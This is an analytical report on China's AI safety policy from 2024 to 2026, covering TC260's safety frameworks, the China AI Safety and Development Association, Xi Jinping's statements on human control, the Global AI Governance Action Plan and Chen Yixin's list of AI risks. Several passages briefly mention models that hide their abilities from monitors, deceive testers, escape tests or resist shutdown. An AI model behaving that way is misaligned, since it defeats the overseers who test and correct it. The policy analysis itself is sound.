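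Between the two versions, the United States tightened the export controls and then eased them for the H20 and H200 chips. Neither change had a clear effect on the clause on supplies. Meanwhile, the passages on loss of control became longer and more alarming. Both versions covered supply pressure without neglecting the other risks.

Two other passages in the 2026 framework may also have been written with the United States in mind. One adds chips to the components that may contain backdoors, or hidden access for outsiders. The other warns that the uneven development of AI is upsetting the balance of cyber capabilities. The day before the framework's release, according to The Straits Times, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, and named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The framework does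 not name the models, but concern about falling behind probably contributed to its cyber section.

TC260's recommendations on export controls are less one-sided than its complaint. In its 2024 framework, TC260 told Chinese developers who provide models abroad to comply with export control requirements, presumably China's own. It proposed responding to foreign restrictions by sharing knowledge, diversifying suppliers and developing chips and software with others. None of these recommendations made safety measures conditional on the US easing its controls.

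### Which recommendations became standards

The recommendations that advanced furthest towards binding rules mostly addressed familiar problems. The 2024 framework proposed visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content so that users could identify its source. TC260's draft list of standards followed in January 2025, and by that October some of the labelling standards were in force, according to Sheehan and Singer. Labels help against fraud and deception, and serve the CAC's long-standing interest in tracing online content.

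The 2024 text called for emergency plans and drills for AI incidents, and on 22 September 2025 TC260 issued practice guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to such incidents. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China points out that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks. An organisation could still use the same procedures if it detected that an advanced model had escaped.

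Ten days after version 2.0 was released, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for classifying and grading AI risks. SESEC gives the planned title as methods for grading AI "application", which suggests that the standard will focus on how AI is used, as two of the three grading factors do. Version 2.0 also calls on regulators in each sector to adapt the grading system to their own fields.

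The generative AI standard that took effect in November 2025 should not be counted as a product of the framework, because the committee had published a draft in May 2024, before version 1.0 existed. In their introduction to the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

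Loss of control entered policy less directly. It was on the January 2025 draft list, and in May 2026 the CAC and other departments named "operational loss of control" as a risk in guidelines on agents. But the most alarming risks in the framework, such as self-replication and the leap in intelligence, have so far affected official vocabulary more than companies' duties.

### Foreign and domestic readers

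TC260 clearly wanted foreigners to read the frameworks. All three have official English versions, and the committee wrote the first explicitly to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. State media continued to stress this connection in 2025, for instance in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). In 2024, the committee suggested an international alliance for AI safety governance that would give developing countries a stronger voice. By 2026, it was recommending the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China had promoted, as a platform for agreeing on rules.

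Version 3.0 also came out at a useful time for diplomacy, because Chinese and American officials were due to hold talks later that month. A brief in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China presented the framework as a guide to Chinese thinking before Xi met Trump. But TC260 had published the two earlier versions in the same week of September in earlier years, when no such meeting explained the timing.

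The CAC released version 2.0 in Kunming during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event it uses to address Chinese officials, companies and the public. The UN General Assembly met a week later, but Sheehan and Singer note that China used those meetings to introduce a separate initiative on spreading the use of AI. They conclude that the framework was mainly for domestic readers and was meant to influence other countries by example. Their best evidence is the later work on standards, including a working group on grading methods, which would be unnecessary if the framework were meant only to impress foreigners.

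The distinction is less sharp for the passages on catastrophic risk, because few of them had become standards by late 2026. Hong and the CAC's website explained the extreme risks in Chinese for domestic readers. Xi also used the frameworks' distinction between "inherent" and "derivative" risks in a July 2026 speech, which DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* examines. Both count against a sceptical reading in which labelling and incident response were the real domestic programme and self-replicating AI was included to reassure foreign readers.

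## The April 2025 Politburo session and the Global AI Governance Action Plan

In April 2025 the United States tightened its chip controls by requiring a licence for exports of Nvidia's H20, and in July it reversed that decision. The Politburo held a study session on AI soon after the first change, on 25 April, and China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan soon after the second, on 26 July. But Chinese official language on AI risk had been changing since January, before the H20 licence requirement.

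### Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos

On 21 January Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, answered a question about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In the official account, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), Ding compared AI policy to driving on an expressway, where a driver who doubts the brakes will not dare to accelerate. In this comparison, safety measures make fast development possible, so a government does not have to choose between safety and speed.

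Ding also warned that a "disorderly competition" between countries over AI would become a "gray rhino", meaning a large, visible danger that people neglect. According to Concordia AI, no senior Chinese official had used either phrase about international AI competition before. Officials had earlier called some financial risks gray rhinos, and government action tended to follow.

Ding warned more about rivalry between states than about the technology itself. He promised that China would not engage in "excessive international competition" eight days after BIS announced its worldwide diffusion rule, so he was probably also criticising Washington. He wanted the UN to lead on AI as it had on nuclear safety and biosecurity. The comparison groups AI with technologies that can kill on a large scale, but Ding did not describe how AI might do so, and he expressed confidence in China's existing rules.

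### AI in emergency planning

On 25 February the government released a revised National Emergency Response Plan, replacing a version from 2005. It added AI safety to the plan's list of risks that authorities must monitor, which also includes animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo held a study session on building a safer China, where Xi called for preventing such dangers in advance. The readout grouped AI with disaster prevention, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity.

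The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 listed almost the same group of hazards. Officials were therefore carrying out an instruction already seven months old, and the chip controls are not needed to explain their actions.

The legislature's annual meeting in March gave AI safety much less attention. The government's main report to the meeting promoted large models and robots but did not mention AI safety. The legislature's Standing Committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. But the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, made its first explicit reference to building safety and ethics into AI research and applications, Concordia AI reports.

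### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Eight Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Three of the founders are academic: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Three are state-supported laboratories: the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The other two, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), are think tanks under the industry ministry.

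The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development, which suited foreigners looking for a Chinese safety institute. "Network" is more accurate than "Association" because the members keep their separate identities.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and concludes that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions. The association also advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to test advanced models itself, although CAICT, the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of AI did so separately. The structure spared the government from choosing one institution over the others and avoided new safety requirements that might slow Chinese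 developers.

The state's role was unclear at first. The association's leaders claimed government support, and Singer and colleagues found the claim credible but could not establish its exact relationship with the state. An official first publicly confirmed this support in July 2025, when Huo Fupeng, who directs an innovation centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, said that the institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government", according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

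Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in global discussions, and only partly from fear of catastrophe. The people it promotes do seem to have that fear. They include Andrew Yao, the computer scientist who had warned of human extinction; Xue Lan, who advises the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. CCID is a stranger choice, since it had little background in AI safety and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to speak for development.

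They also suggested judging the association's early influence by how seriously leaders treated the most advanced AI at that July's WAIC, the AI conference in Shanghai. The result was mixed. The association organised a plenary session on development and safety, the conference's first main session to focus on safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

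The session also produced an updated set of voluntary company commitments. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, had endorsed the original in December 2024, and five more had now joined. Signatories promised to do more to assess the abuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios" and to prevent risks in "frontier fields", but the text defined neither term. The companies' published examples of their efforts were too general to show how safe any of their models were.

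### Xi's "unprecedented risks"

The Politburo met on 25 April to study "the development and supervision of artificial intelligence". In the readout, translated by CSET as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities for development and "unprecedented risks and challenges". He told officials to speed up work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards. He also told them to build systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

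Governments plan for floods and epidemics in much the same way, by watching for signs of trouble, warning those who need to act and then containing the damage. For AI, this approach works best when harm builds up visibly, as when a new kind of fraud spreads. It works less well for a model that hides its abilities from the people monitoring it, a problem that TC260 described in its safety framework the following year.

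Specialists in DigiChina's forum on the session disagreed about how much had changed. Scott Singer considered the session Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation to follow soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, both of Concordia AI, pointed out that the leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented". They also found it unusual for such a document to include a whole paragraph on safety. But they thought Xi had mostly emphasized existing priorities more strongly. The expert committee's 2021 ethical norms and the new emergency plan already referred to similar mechanisms.

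Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed when the technology had changed so much. Xi did not mention large language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence, and he did not name any specific danger. She saw further evidence in the choice of lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, an older specialist in computer vision and pattern recognition whose field was not the one advancing rapidly.

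Zheng's next major speech, at WAIC in July, weakens that last point. He argued that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that once it controlled its own training it might "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that countries or companies that rushed to deploy AI for a temporary advantage would probably weaken human oversight. Concordia AI says he had not previously spoken in public about such dangers. He may have told the Politburo the same thing in April, but the readout records only that he gave an explanation and made suggestions.

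Singer also thought Xi's description of AI as a public good for humanity echoed language that an international group of AI scientists had used in Venice in 2024. If Xi was borrowing from them, he changed the meaning. The scientists had called AI safety a public good, while Xi applied the phrase to AI itself, in a passage about helping developing countries obtain it.

### Self-reliance in the same readout

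Most of the April readout is about developing and using AI, and one paragraph near the end covers risk. Xi told officials to concentrate on mastering high-end chips and basic software, and in the same instruction called for an "autonomously controllable" system. He also said that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and key core technologies, a sentence that appears in the official Chinese text but not in CSET's translation. Other paragraphs cover research, industry, data, computing power, public purchasing and education.

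Paul Triolo of the Asia Society called the instruction on chips "a direct response" to a threat that Chinese leaders probably saw as existential. He mentioned American policies such as the diffusion rule, which BIS had not yet withdrawn. The instruction could also have been a reaction to the H20 restriction, which Washington had told Nvidia about 16 days before the session. But China wanted self-reliance in chips before the controls, so American pressure better explains why the instruction was urgent than why it was given at all.

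The H20 restriction is an even weaker explanation for the session itself. ChinaTalk considers DeepSeek the obvious reason that the Politburo took up AI again after seven years. The Chinese startup had released a model in January that performed about as well as leading American systems while using less powerful chips. If preparations for the session began that month, as ChinaTalk suggests they may have, the Politburo had chosen its subject well before the restriction.

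The party published its strongest general statement about AI risk soon after a tightening of US chip export controls, and alongside a call for Chinese-made chips. The simple spiral model predicts otherwise. But the statement was too vague to show that Xi was worried about catastrophe in particular, so it is only modest evidence against the model.

### The safety proposals in the Action Plan

China published the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, the opening day of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The English text (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, 2025) has 13 points, most of them about spreading AI through infrastructure, data, industry and help for developing countries. The introduction repeats Xi's April statement that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks.

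The plan's official status is slightly unclear. Concordia AI points out that the conference issued it, not the central government directly, and that no ministry took responsibility for carrying it out. The government nevertheless treated it as a Chinese position. Four days after the plan's release, China's representative sent it to the UN Secretary-General in a letter, the Spanish version of which is titled *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (United Nations, 2025).

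Point 10 of the Global AI Governance Action Plan contains most of its safety proposals. The plan calls on countries to assess AI risks promptly, prepare specific measures against them and build a widely supported safety framework. It also calls on them to manage AI by category and level of risk, and to set up a system for testing and evaluating it. The plan does not specify which dangers to test for or what result would count as a failure.

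The most practical proposal in point 10 of the Action Plan is clearer in Chinese than in English. The English version calls for "the sharing of information as well as the development of emergency response", while the Chinese calls for mechanisms (机制) to share threat information (威胁信息) and handle emergencies. In cybersecurity, organisations share this kind of information so that an attack on one can serve as a warning to the rest. An AI laboratory that caught its model breaking out of a test could likewise alert laboratories in other countries before their models did the same. The Action Plan does not specify who would run such a channel, what members would have to report, or how to protect commercial and military secrets.

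In the same point, the Action Plan calls for more investment in making AI interpretable, transparent and safe. Interpretability research studies why a model produces a particular output, which could help reveal a model that is deceiving its testers. The plan also calls for AI services to be traceable so that authorities can find those who misuse them. The rest of point 10 covers data security, personal information and sharing good practice.

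Smaller safety measures appear in other parts of the plan:

- Point 5 asks open-source communities to adopt technical safety guidelines and a system for checking compliance.
- Point 8 calls for faster work on standards for security, industry and ethics through international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.
- Point 9 tells public bodies to assess regularly the safety of the AI they use in health care, education and transport.
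- Point 12 suggests platforms on which countries would recognise each other's safety tests.

Mutual recognition could save developing countries from building their own laboratories. It would also require them to trust foreign tests, and a country that accepted Chinese tests would in effect accept China's standard for model safety, which covers political content.

### What changed from the 2023 Initiative

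Compared with Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, the plan gives more detail on procedures and less on dangers.

| Subject | Initiative, October 2023 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI "always remains under human control" | General references to "controllability" |
| Testing | A system based on risk levels | A similar system, plus mutual recognition of tests |
| Emergencies | "Rapid and effective response" | Mechanisms for threat information and emergency response |
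| Misuse | By terrorists, "extreme forces" and organised crime | Misuse in general, with traceable services as a remedy |
| Military AI | Prudence, especially from major powers | No mention |
| Open source | AI technologies open to the public | Safety guidelines, and an open flow of "non-sensitive" resources |
| Foreign restrictions | Opposition to exclusive groups, monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" | A call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" |
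| United Nations | Talks on an institution to govern AI | Support for a scientific panel and a global dialogue |

The small change on open source is useful because it reduces the conflict between the initiative's aims of sharing AI and keeping it from terrorists. The word "non-sensitive" now allows governments to keep some technology closed, and the safety guidelines give open-source developers a responsibility that the initiative had not mentioned.

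The plan's most important omission is human control. The ambiguous word "controllability" is a poor substitute, but officials had not abandoned the idea. On the day the plan came out, Premier Li Qiang told the conference that humans should always control AI. In September, according to AI Safety in China, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the UN Security Council the same thing and warned about terrorists and lethal autonomous weapons. Those were the other two safety subjects that the drafters had left out.

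The plan most likely omits military AI and accusations against Washington because its drafters wanted governments, companies and researchers to join practical projects, and neither subject would have helped recruit them. The easing of the H20 controls that month could explain the milder wording on trade restrictions, but Li kept the complaint in his speech, which counts against that explanation.

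### Li Qiang's speech and the American plan

Li, China's second-ranking leader, opened the conference on 26 July. He said that the risks of AI had attracted wide attention and that more agreement was urgently needed on how to balance development and security. According to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025), he also warned that technological monopolies, controls and blockades would make AI the preserve of a few countries and companies. He said China would promote open-source AI and share its advances, particularly with developing countries.

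Li named an "insufficient supply of computing power and chips" as a bottleneck, a frank statement for a premier to make to foreign guests. Washington had agreed that same month to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Li presented the shortage as a problem for development, and the published accounts do not show him connecting it to safety or offering anything in exchange for chips. The government did not release the full speech. Concordia AI, whose staff attended, found its main messages very similar to those of his speech at the previous year's conference, when the H20 was still on sale in China.

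Three days before Li spoke, the White House had published America's AI Action Plan. President Trump promised to "remove red tape and onerous regulation" and aimed to secure American dominance of AI. ANSI, which coordinates American standards, notes the close timing of the two plans in *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). The contrast with Washington's competitive language suited Beijing, which could offer cooperation.

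The Chinese plan was almost certainly not a reply to the American one. WAIC takes place every July, and three days is too little time for several ministries to clear a 13-point document. The plan's main ideas also come from the 2023 initiative and Xi's April speech. Chinese officials may have known an American strategy was coming and adjusted their tone, but none of the plan's safety proposals depend on that strategy.

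### Which safety proposals China has carried out

The clearest progress has been on emergency response inside China. TC260's September 2025 guidelines for companies that provide AI services cover incidents involving harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. Companies should rate each incident on a four-level scale, contain it, for instance by suspending the service, and report significant ones to regulators. AI Safety in China connects the guidelines to Xi's instruction in April. It gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of a top-level incident, so the procedures serve the state's long-standing concern with content as well as technical safety.

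Xi's call for faster lawmaking had a more modest result. On 28 October 2025 the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law, adding an article under which the state will support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight. The article creates no new duties for developers, so Singer's prediction of imminent regulation was only partly right, at least for 2025.

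The UN's members as a whole created the scientific panel and the global dialogue that the plan supported, and Ma endorsed both in September 2025. That month, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Supporting UN bodies was by then an easy way for China to look more cooperative than Washington, so that support is weaker evidence of concern about dangerous AI.

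Most other follow-up has been about spreading the technology. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) describes a new Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which opened alongside the plan and was set up to work on capacity building and international rules. The center, which is at Fudan University, later reviewed what China had done and highlighted open-source models, training, digital infrastructure and industrial projects. At the end of a longer list, it recommended that developing countries build up safety evaluation tools. It complained that export controls and technology alliances were narrowing the choices of smaller countries.

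Officials released two further plans at WAIC on 17 July 2026. The planning agency and other departments wrote one on international cooperation. Its eight areas include data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The industry ministry helped guide the other, on AI ethics, which asks countries to cooperate on managing risk, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

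### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In his July 2025 speech, Li also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, and of the speech's proposals this was the one China pursued most actively afterwards. State media said the organisation would promote cooperation on innovation, wider access to AI and coordinated governance, and that its headquarters would "tentatively" be in Shanghai. Ma told the UN in September that the organisation could complement the UN's own bodies. Xi repeated the proposal at the APEC summit in South Korea that autumn.

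Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, among them Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Brazil. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says the members want AI to develop in "a beneficial, safe and fair direction", the same three adjectives Xi used at the April 2025 study session. Caixin Global (2026) notes that the organisation is outside the UN system, although its members promise to follow the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

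A council of WAICO members will make decisions, and a secretariat will carry them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members after eight more countries joined, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The list includes neither the United States nor any European Union member. SESEC questions how an organisation whose members mostly have limited technology will balance training with setting standards, and whether members will simply adopt Chinese standards.

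Safety is among the organisation's general aims, which include reducing risks and promoting trustworthy AI, but its three working priorities are to build up members' ability to use AI, match suppliers with customers, and support the UN. None includes the exchange of threat information that the Action Plan had proposed. Even if members set up such an exchange, it would not include the American companies that build many of the most capable models unless the US government agreed to take part.

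Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to do so and that the organisation now had 38 founding members. According to Xinhua, he also said that China was still working to get the organisation running and would focus it on practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

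## Xi Jinping's 2026 statements on AI and human control

On 17 July 2026, the day after the founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization signed their agreement, Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at WAIC in Shanghai. He said that AI must always stay under human control and called for better measures to prevent a loss of control. The speech is the highest-ranking Chinese statement to mention losing control of AI. The Central Committee's Third Plenum decision has more formal authority, but its clause on AI safety did not mention any specific danger.

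The choice of speaker was also a signal. Premier Li Qiang had opened the conference in 2024, according to China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024), and again in 2025. Xi had never attended in person, noted Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, in a DigiChina forum where specialists discussed the speech. The government published the full text in Chinese and English, so readers can check the specialists' interpretations against what Xi said.

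### From the five-year plan to the science conference

Nine months earlier, in its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), the party's Central Committee had called for the use of AI throughout research, industry, public services and government. It also told officials to strengthen AI governance by improving laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards, the same four things Xi had listed at the April 2025 Politburo session. In a separate passage on national security, it listed AI among the emerging fields in which the state should build up its security capabilities, along with data, biology, outer space and the deep sea.

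An earlier version of that list predates the chip controls. According to a commentary in the CAC's journal, the Politburo reviewed a national security strategy for 2021 to 2025 in November 2021 and called for better governance of biosecurity, cybersecurity, data security and AI security. Neither the strategy's summary nor the recommendations for the new plan explains what might go wrong with AI.

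Officials understood the plan mainly as a call to develop AI. *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (Li, 2025) reported that Wu Dong, the CAC's chief engineer, told a conference in November 2025 that China would keep prioritizing AI development in the new plan period. Xi began his first inspection trip of 2026 at a Beijing industrial park for home-grown information technology, where he looked at AI and robots.

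On 30 January 2026, Xi told officials to prepare for new risks such as "technology going out of control" (技术失控), ethical lapses and the misuse of data, according to the published text of his speech. He also told them to build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He was speaking at a Politburo study session on "future industries", the party's label for fields such as quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI, which operates robots and other machines.

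The remark was about new technologies in general, but official media soon applied it to AI. *AI Safety in China #25*, the 2 February issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, reported that state media had begun referring to AI "loss of control" after the session. The CAC's journal later quoted the January passage in its commentary on AI and cybersecurity.

On 8 July Xi addressed about 4,300 scientists and officials at a national science conference. In the full text printed by Hubei Daily (2026), he called AI and other frontier technologies a "double-edged sword" and again asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He did not mention loss of control. He also told the audience to speed up self-reliance in science and technology, and named integrated circuits as a priority.

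| Speech in 2026 | Main audience | Position of the passage on risk | Wording on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study session, 30 January | Party leadership | Last of five points | "Technology going out of control", for future industries in general |
| Science conference, 8 July | Chinese scientists and officials | Last of six points | Technology should be "safe and controllable" |
| WAIC keynote, 17 July | Foreign leaders and delegates | Second of four points, and again near the end | AI "always under human control"; measures against "loss of control" |

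### The wording of the keynote

The second of Xi's four points was about risk. In the official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and asked countries to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He said they should put in place laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also called on them to prevent malicious use and ensure that AI is "always under human control".

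Almost all of what Xi said about AI and human control in 2026 repeats earlier Chinese texts, especially the 2023 initiative and the readout of the April 2025 study session. He did, however, shift responsibility for control. In 2023 it fell on developers, but in 2026 he tied it to laws and warning systems, which are the work of governments.

Xi refers to loss of control near the end, and the wording is stronger in the Chinese original. In the English version, he says that AI is advancing "at a staggering speed" and that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese, he says that the faster the technology develops, the more promptly people must improve those measures. He does not say what the measures are, or that anyone should slow down if the measures fall behind.

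Elsewhere the English version makes the speech sound more cautious than it was. Xi said in Chinese that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (安全), which can mean either "safety" or "security". In the English, China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", and development is no longer an equal goal. The translators also rendered his old formula "*anquan*, reliable and controllable" as "safe, secure and controllable", which includes both meanings of *anquan* but omits "reliable".

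The shorter English account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes the passage on human control and early warning but omits the sentence on loss of control. It also leaves out much of the speech's imagery, so the ministry was probably just shortening the text. Still, the officials who shortened it did not consider the sentence on loss of control essential.

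Xi compared AI to a "fine steed" that gallops with "both speed and stability". In 2023 China's UN ambassador had compared it to a runaway wild horse. Xi's comparison makes the same point as Ding Xuexiang's remark at Davos about brakes.

Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional organisations, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. None of these new promises concerned controlling AI. He set no target, date or budget for the warning systems he wanted for AI itself.

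### Whether Xi meant misaligned AI

Arcesati considers the keynote to be Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. The wording supports her view, since the term *shikong* (失控) occurs once, in a sentence about the development of AI technology, whereas in January Xi was talking about future industries as a group.

Arcesati doubts, however, that China's leaders are worried about alignment in the technical sense. Her doubt is reasonable, because Xi did not describe a machine that deceives people, copies itself or resists shutdown. His sentence could also describe a technology that spreads faster than regulators can write rules for it. She points to an essay in the party's leading theory journal, published the day before the speech, that seems to favour a broad idea of human control, including the preservation of people's own judgment and power in a world full of AI.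 A society could lose these even if every system did exactly what its makers wanted.

Arcesati sees the word "inherent" (内生) as one clue that Xi may have meant flaws in the models themselves. Chinese specialists do use the word in this sense. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in a Chinese engineering journal, divide the risks of large language models into those that arise inside the model and those that arise when people apply it. The first group would include a model developing its own goals, but also a model making up facts.

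TC260's 2024 framework weakens the clue further, because it listed interrupted chip supplies, but not loss of control, among the "inherent" risks. An official who learned the term from that framework could have taken Xi's phrase as a reference to American export controls.

Jiang Tianjiao (2026), a scholar at Fudan University, read the keynote in a way closer to the older concerns. He wrote in the state magazine *Beijing Review* that AI should not become a tool of competition and monopoly for a few countries. The dangers he listed were data security, cyber risks and the development gap.

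### A change of posture, and the prospect of tighter rules

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives more weight to where Xi raised safety in the keynote than to the words he used. Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of a speech or mention it in a catch-all sentence. Lu sees its prominence in the keynote as a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and connects the shift to the progress of Chinese models.

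The keynote fits this description better than the science conference, which Lu also cites. At the conference, Xi gave ethics and safety two full paragraphs, but they were the last of his six points, and the subject had also come last in January. Xi placed risk earlier only when speaking to foreigners. The change in posture is therefore clearest in diplomacy, where it requires the least of China. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China still makes only modest demands on the developers of general-purpose models.

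Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China thinks the speech shows that AI regulation has risen substantially on the government's agenda. She predicts more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what developers may release. She also expects China to stay with open-source AI for now, although training costs are rising and powerful open models are riskier to release.

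The text supports her on open source. In his first point, Xi encouraged "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" without adding a safety condition. China's 2025 Action Plan had limited the free flow of open-source resources to "non-sensitive" ones.

Xi's call for laws and warning systems gives less support to Schaefer's prediction about regulation, because he addressed it to all countries. He said only that China was "continuously improving" its own rules, which a Chinese ministry could not treat as an order. Schaefer's case is stronger if it includes the study sessions of April 2025 and January 2026, where Xi gave similar instructions directly to officials. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. That is still some way short of the pre-release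 tests Schaefer predicted.

Arcesati's two expectations are also in tension. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so a serious test for loss of control would sometimes have to block a release. She mentions media reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open models, but she cannot tell whether the motive would be fear of unsafe AI or of Chinese know-how leaking abroad.

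### Chen Yixin's six risks

Two months after the keynote, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and head of China's main intelligence agency, published an essay on the dangers of AI that worried him. It appeared on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's journal. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, Chen describes AI as "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers", with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline. According to Caixin, he presented better AI governance as a way to carry out the new five-year plan's reforms of the national security system.

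The table follows the Chinese text of his six risks, in his order.

| Risk | Chen's examples | Where he locates the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes and automated accounts that spread rumours and stir up conflict | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
| Cyberattack | Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber; fully automated hacking | "Some countries and organisations" |
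| Espionage and leaks | AI-assisted intelligence gathering; secrets typed into foreign AI products; insecure open-source agents | Foreign spies, careless users and flawed software |
| Technological monopoly | Entity lists, technology controls and closed-source models | Countries that lead in AI |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, bias, unclear responsibility | The technology, and laws that lag behind it |
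| Warfare | AI for intelligence and targeting in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Militaries with better algorithms |

Chen put the security of the regime first. He wrote that more than 500 million people in China used AI products by June 2026, and that China's enemies could use generative AI to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. He called this a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security. This is the old concern with content control, applied to foreign "cognitive warfare" instead of domestic users asking chatbots forbidden questions. Chen's decision to put regime security first supports the China Media Project's view that political security comes before everything else, at least for this ministry, whose job is to protect the party's rule.

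Chen called the American models Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber signs of a new stage in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale and both attack and defence run automatically. He said the serious risk to China's critical infrastructure comes from the countries and organisations that can now use such tools. In *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, Martin (2026) points out that Chen did not accuse anyone of having used either model against China or discuss China's own hacking operations.

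Other governments share this fear. Martin notes that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, had warned in June that frontier models could change cyber operations within months. A Chinese security minister would have reason to worry about American cyber models even without the US chip controls.

None of Chen's six risks is AI escaping human control. His third category includes open-source agents, but the danger he describes is that outsiders might use them to take over a user's device. Only his fifth category is mainly about technology causing harm without an adversary, and it concerns biased decisions and unclear liability. Less than two weeks earlier, on 1 September, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, had given reporters a different list. Wang said that leaps in models' abilities were overturning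 traditional security methods and that a risk of "extreme loss of control" was emerging, according to 钛媒体's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The CAC and the intelligence service both talk about AI *anquan*, but the intelligence service focuses mostly on threats from adversaries.

### One vocabulary for fear of AI and fear of the United States

The fifth and last risk on Wang's list was "technological hegemony", a phrase from diplomatic complaints that refers to the United States without naming it. The list therefore presented it as the same general kind of danger as extreme loss of control.

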